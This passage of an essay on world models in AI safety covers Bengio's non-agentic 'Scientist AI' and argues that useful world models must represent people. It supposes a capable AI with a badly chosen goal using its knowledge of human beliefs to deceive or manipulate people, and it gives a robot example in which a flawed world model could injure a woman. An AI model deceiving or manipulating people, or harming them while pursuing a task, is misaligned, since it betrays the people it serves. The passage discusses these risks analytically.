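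One way to avoid this is not to build the agent. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world but doesn't act on it. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the risks of actions they propose.

Worden also makes the second objection, that leaving people out of a world model can itself cause harm. A model that covers only physics can't predict how an action will affect people's relationships, expectations or decisions, so Worden argues that it must also cover the social and mental worlds.

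For example, suppose a woman wrongly believes a saw is unplugged and is about to clean the blade, while a nearby robot has the task of testing the saw. A world model that predicts people will act on the true state of the world, as they do in many generated videos, would predict that she will keep her hands away. The robot's search would then not rule out switching the saw on.

Knowing what people believe makes it easier both to deceive them and to avoid hurting them by accident. For a robot arm that moves cups to match a photo, accidents are the bigger danger, because manipulating people would not improve its score. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern is more serious for a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. But if such a system can achieve many goals that depend on people, the world-model theorem suggests that it will have learned a lot about them, whatever data it started from, so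 we probably can't rely on ignorance to keep it from manipulating them.

It would also be hard to keep a useful system ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is difficult to tell an AI what to do without relying on its knowledge of people, and that even abstract tasks reveal something about whoever set them. Assran and colleagues note that photos are an awkward way to give a robot its goals outside the lab, and suggest linking world models to language models. For example, a woman who wants a robot to put her keys back in the drawer would rather say so than photograph the result. If a language model interprets her request, the robot can draw on what that model learned about people from text.
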